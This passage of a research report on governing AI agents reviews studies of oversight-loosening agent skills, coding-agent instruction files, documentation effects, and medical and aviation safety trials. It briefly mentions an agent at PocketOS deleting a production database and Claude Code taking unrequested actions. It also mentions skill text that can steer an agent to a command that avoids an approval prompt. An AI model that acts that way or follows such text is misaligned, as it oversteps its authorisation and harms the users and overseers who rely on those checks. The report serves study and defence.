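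Security scanners are a poor defence against this because they look for malicious skills. Sanko and Tian tested two scanners. The better one found 46% of the lines that loosened oversight, and 23% of its warnings were about lines that tightened it. When the researchers asked the language model behind that scanner about oversight instead of malice, it found 61% of the loosening lines, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

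Sanko and Tian studied the text of the skills but did not test what agents did after reading them. A skill cannot switch off an approval prompt that separate software enforces, though it may direct the agent to a command that avoids the prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents do tend to follow similar documents, the instruction files that programmers put in a project to tell coding agents how it is organised, how to test it and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects had such a file.

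The researchers gave four coding agents 300 tasks from an established benchmark and 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose programmers had provided an instruction file. Each agent tried every task without a file and with one written by a language model, and also tried the new tasks with the programmers' file. The model-written files lowered success by 0.5% on the benchmark and 2% on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The programmers' files raised success by 2.4%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, but the programmers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

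The files raised costs because the agents followed them and so did more testing and exploration. General descriptions of a project did not help, perhaps because an agent can find the same information in the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent would not find elsewhere. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which instruction files made agents more efficient, so the effect on cost may depend on the agent and the file. The agents in the February test ran older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

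Instruction files may still improve safety, because the test measured whether the finished code worked. A rule against deleting live data would not improve that score even if it prevented a disaster. In the experiment by Qu, Zhang and colleagues, telling Claude Code what it was authorised to do eliminated its unrequested actions. A short file of limits may therefore be more useful than a long description of the project, but the agent's permissions should enforce the most important limits in case the agent misreads the file.

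### Whether documents change what people do

Karen Boyd tested how datasheets affect machine learning engineers in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working on a problem with an unfamiliar dataset that raised ethical concerns. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. They referred to it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

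The study is direct evidence that a document can draw attention to a problem, but it was small and the participants knew a researcher was listening. At work, an engineer with a deadline might never open the document. Noticing a problem prevents harm only if someone then changes the data or abandons the project, and a single session cannot show how often that happens.

Liang and colleagues later measured whether people downloaded a model, a decision they made without being watched. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. For the 16 models in one batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the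 same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch.

Even a consistent rise in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. If a card warned that a medical model was unreliable for children, a children's hospital should not download it. A better experiment would give people a model that suits some tasks and not others, then compare how often people with and without the card chose it for the wrong tasks.

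The tests of Caper provide stronger evidence that a record can affect a decision, since its approver prevented more harm when it had a report of what a command had done. The approver was a language model, which reads every report it receives. But unlike most model cards, the report was also short, described the particular action under review and arrived before the decision.

### Ritual or working record

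Kroll and colleagues object that companies often treat documentation as a safety measure in its own right. They consider it an open empirical question whether model cards and similar documents improve communication and reduce risk. Without evidence that they do, preparing them can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". They add that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none, because it can hide a growing risk while everyone believes someone is managing it.

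In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The safety case may have done harm by giving people a reason to stop looking for dangers.

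Kroll and colleagues largely accept that some safety work is impossible without records. They distinguish transparency, which only makes information available, from traceability, which connects a record to a particular use of it. Investigators use flight recorders to reconstruct a crash. On a large building site, contractors use checklists to see what the others have finished, so that nobody closes a wall before the electrician has checked the wiring. Programmers' tools automatically save every version of the code, but programmers often don't record why they changed it.

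AI agents need the same kinds of handover and investigation. When the shop's head of engineering leaves, the successor needs to know which exceptions to the agent's permissions are still open. After an accident, investigators need to know what the agent could reach and which safeguards worked. Kumar, HN and colleagues usually could not establish this for the incidents in their registry. Better records would have helped, although somebody would still have had to act on the findings.

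The two positions are compatible because the criticism is of documents that nobody uses, and the reply is about using them. Kroll and colleagues conclude that documents matter only as part of a practice in which people work through decisions, incidents and plans. A manager can test for this by asking what would change if an entry were different. If the shop's last successful restore had been a year ago and the agent could still delete accounts the next morning, the entry on recovery would be a ritual with no effect on what the agent is allowed to do.

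The shop could make that entry matter by having its software issue a deletion login only if a restore has succeeded in the past 30 days. The date should come from the backup system, because a busy employee could enter a false one. This check would sometimes delay harmless work, and it works only for facts that software can verify. Someone would still have to talk with supervisors to find out whether they have enough time to review properly.

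Writing such a record need not cost much. The new model cards in the study by Liang and colleagues took about 40 minutes each to write. If the shop's record took as long and an employee's time cost £60 an hour, each version would cost £40, and the record would pay for itself if one version in 250 prevented a £10,000 loss. Testing the permissions and restoring the backup would take longer than writing down the results, but those tests can reveal a hazard even if nobody reads the record.

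A company with many agents could find out whether the record itself helps by requiring the tests for all of them and a written record for only a randomly chosen half. It could then compare how many expired exceptions remained open in each half, and how long a new supervisor took to stop an agent in a drill.

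## Trials of organisational safety measures in medicine and aviation

Hospitals have run trials of organisational safety measures for years, counting deaths and infections in each group. Airlines began training crews to work together in the early 1980s. The case for treating AI agents as part of a sociotechnical system draws on both industries because they introduced checklists, team training and clearer authority long before anyone proposed them for agents. The results are mixed, and the reasons some programmes did better than others help show what a deployer should copy.

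### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require team members to talk to each other. For example, they give their names and roles, and the surgeon says how much blood loss to expect.

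*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Ontario's government later required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined the results in 101 of them. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals.

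| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |

The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed during the year could have contributed to the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the project (the Hawthorne effect). The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which is one plausible cause of the improvement. But at one hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that figure did not change. Complications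 there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so either the conversations helped or something other than the checklist did.

Checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The odds of death after their introduction were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth, but not with a halving. If the small observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

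Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because nearly 90% of the operations were planned and about 60% did not involve a hospital stay. Even in the 2009 study, the fall in the death rate at hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. Urbach and colleagues also counted complications from administrative records, which miss some that a researcher would find in patients' charts.

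It is unclear how well Ontario's teams used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but the government did not require formal team training. The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted these figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell sharply only in those operations, though teams have more time for a checklist when the patient is not an emergency. Similarly, a deployer's records may show that a human approved 98% of an agent's deletions without showing whether anyone checked them.

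People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods in an article published by Longwoods. They had a stake in the checklist's success, but a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence whether it finds a large benefit or no benefit.

The Norwegian trial used a stronger design, called a stepped wedge. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart. For much of the trial, some specialties used the checklist while others did not, which helps to separate its effect from a general improvement over time. This design suits measures that managers intend to give everyone eventually.

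Drawing lots among only five groups cannot balance them well. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total without the checklist to 55% with it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. But that analysis left out 820 operations in which teams skipped all or part of the checklist. Based on the published totals, about 15% of those operations had complications, also well below the original 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, or complications may have been falling for another reason.

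Other studies have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but deaths did not fall. Checklists probably prevent some harm when teams use them properly and had previously been skipping important steps. There is much less evidence that requiring hospitals to report checklist use does the same.

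### Bloodstream infections in Michigan and England

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in Michigan built on five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin, and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed. The programme also gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

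According to AHRQ's *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. In *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni (2010) found that rates stayed low for another 18 months.

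The original study had no comparison group either. A few units had very high infection rates, which pulled the average far above the median, and extreme rates tend to fall on their own. The units also introduced the infection measures together with three other safety measures, including a daily sheet of goals for each patient, according to Wiki Journal Club's *Keystone ICU Project*. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to the problem, rather than the particular practices, might explain the result.

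England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that the infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But units joined in stages, so the researchers could also track infections before each group's training. Infections were already falling by then, and they did not fall faster afterwards. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, though the programme did not target them. The researchers concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, after years of national campaigns against hospital infections.

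If England had measured infections only at the start and end of its programme, the programme would have looked as successful as Michigan's. This raises the question of how much Michigan would have improved without its programme. Jill Marsteller and colleagues partly addressed this in a randomised trial, published in 2012, of the Michigan approach in 45 American intensive care units, some of which started several months before the others. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those still waiting. The first group started with a higher rate, but the difference remained large after adjustment. The programme therefore seems able to prevent infections, although it may add little where hospitals already follow most of its practices. A company that already keeps its backups out of its agents' reach should likewise expect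 less benefit from a new safety programme than PocketOS could have.

### Crew resource management

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain act. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up, captains to listen, and everyone to divide the work and check one another.

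Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, usually in a simulator, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying became safer. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies, Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

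Airline accidents are too rare for an ordinary trial of crew training. Suppose that one flight in two million ends in a fatal accident and that the training halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 90 million flights by crews with the training and 90 million by crews without it. In the decades when airlines adopted crew training, they also introduced better simulators, more reliable engines and automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft. Flying became much safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from crew training. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped to develop the training, accepted that it could not be validated using accident rates.

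Surgery provides a better test because deaths are more common. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported on American veterans' hospitals that had given operating teams training based on crew resource management. Deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% in 34 that had not yet received it. The hospitals were not randomly chosen, and the programme included briefings and checklists as well as a change in how people spoke to each other.

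Attitudes can also stay the same while outcomes improve. Complications fell when the Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist, but a separate study by Haugen and colleagues did not find the improvement in safety culture that they had expected. If a company surveys its programmers after a course on supervising agents, it will learn whether they valued the course, but it would have to plant mistakes in the agents' work to find out whether the programmers now catch more of them.

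### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, point out that most medical studies of language models use past cases. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI adviser during nearly 40,000 real visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but they could overrule it.

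Penda gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, in effect at random. For the first month they had training but little encouragement to use it. Penda then began an active rollout in which respected colleagues coached their peers, and each clinician learned how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with others. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits:

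| Type of error | Fewer errors with the tool, first month | Fewer errors with the tool, active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The figures for the second period imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

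At first, clinicians using AI Consult left 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. By the end, this had fallen to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% for the others. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not display red alerts reliably at the time, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

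Active rollout probably helped, but the study didn't isolate its effect. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and clinicians gained practice. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% and 6.8% to 18.3% for treatment errors), so chance could explain the difference. Penda could have tested the effect of active rollout by coaching a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

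The error rates are also limited because the raters saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda called patients eight days later, those whose clinicians had the tool were not statistically significantly more likely to say they felt better.

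A trial of whether patients benefited followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

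The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* has a headline about the favourable finding. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly, but patient outcomes did not clearly differ between the groups.

Clinicians often ignored the advice, the opposite problem to that of the doctors in Pakistan who accepted planted errors. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and disregarded 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the active rollout a few weeks earlier. This fits the view that warnings need organisational support, but the two studies measured different outcomes, so comparing them does not prove it.

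### Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save a patient's life. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff of possible cases. In 2019, Lance Downing and colleagues reported a randomised test of one such alert at an American hospital. The alert appeared in the electronic record for some patients and stayed hidden for others. It made no detectable difference to how soon patients got antibiotics.

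Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported a better result in 2024 from a stepped-wedge trial of about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Their alert used simple measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and nurses had to acknowledge it, assess the patient and tell a doctor. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts.

The nurses' routine may not explain the difference, because the hospitals, patients, software and outcomes also differed. The Saudi trial shows that the alert and the routine worked when used together. To find out how much the routine added, researchers would have to give every ward the same alert and only some of them the routine.

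Comparisons within one hospital system can also mislead. Roy Adams and colleagues studied an AI warning system in five American hospitals in 2022. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. A prompt response may have saved some of these patients, but clinicians may also confirm an alert faster when the case is easier to recognise, or when the ward is quiet enough for everyone to get better care.

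### How far the findings transfer to agents

The findings about people probably transfer best. A programmer who dismisses a warning is in much the same position as a clinician at Penda, and a deployer can remove false alarms, deliver warnings faster and show people how they have responded to them. For clinicians without the tool, the software at Penda recorded each warning but did not display it. A deployer could test a new approver this way for a month by counting how many harmful and harmless actions it would have blocked.

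Speed is a larger obstacle. A surgical team can pause for a minute because everyone it needs is in the room, while the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. For agents, software has to enforce the pause. One advantage over hospital practice is that software can require a check before every deletion, although it cannot ensure that the person answering the prompt thinks about it.

Agents also change faster than hospital equipment. Michigan's units could follow the same five practices for years because catheters and bacteria stayed much the same. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their result is specific to one version of a model. They tested GPT-4o in mid-2025 and published in 2026, when much stronger models were available. Protections that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as a backup that no agent can delete, should remain more useful after an update than a reviewer's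 knowledge of the old model's usual mistakes.

If an update introduces a fault into thousands of copies of an agent, they can all make the same mistake within an hour. Hospitals rarely face this risk, because when one surgeon forgets to give antibiotics, surgeons elsewhere still give them. An average loss rate from independent hospitals is therefore a poor guide to losses that happen simultaneously. Programmers already limit such damage by releasing new software to a small share of users first. If they chose that share at random, each release would also be a randomised trial.

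A company that runs many copies of an agent can also run trials too large for most hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 11% to 7%, the change that Haynes and colleagues found, it would need about 800 tasks in each group. For a fall from one failure in 10,000 tasks to one in 20,000, it would need about 470,000 in each group. With 5,000 agents that each complete 20 tasks a day, it could finish the larger trial in ten days. Haynes and colleagues did not randomly assign operating rooms because staff would have carried the checklist's habits from one room to another. Agents that share no memory would not carry habits between groups, but their human supervisors would, so a trial of supervisors' training or workload should assign whole teams.

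Companies would still have to agree on what to count. Michigan's hospitals could measure their progress because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had supplied a common definition of an infection, and the hospitals' infection specialists collected the data. AI agents have no equivalent of infections per 1,000 catheter-days. As a simple start, deployers could report wrongful deletions per 1,000 deletions, counted from the database's own records by someone other than the agent's supervisor.
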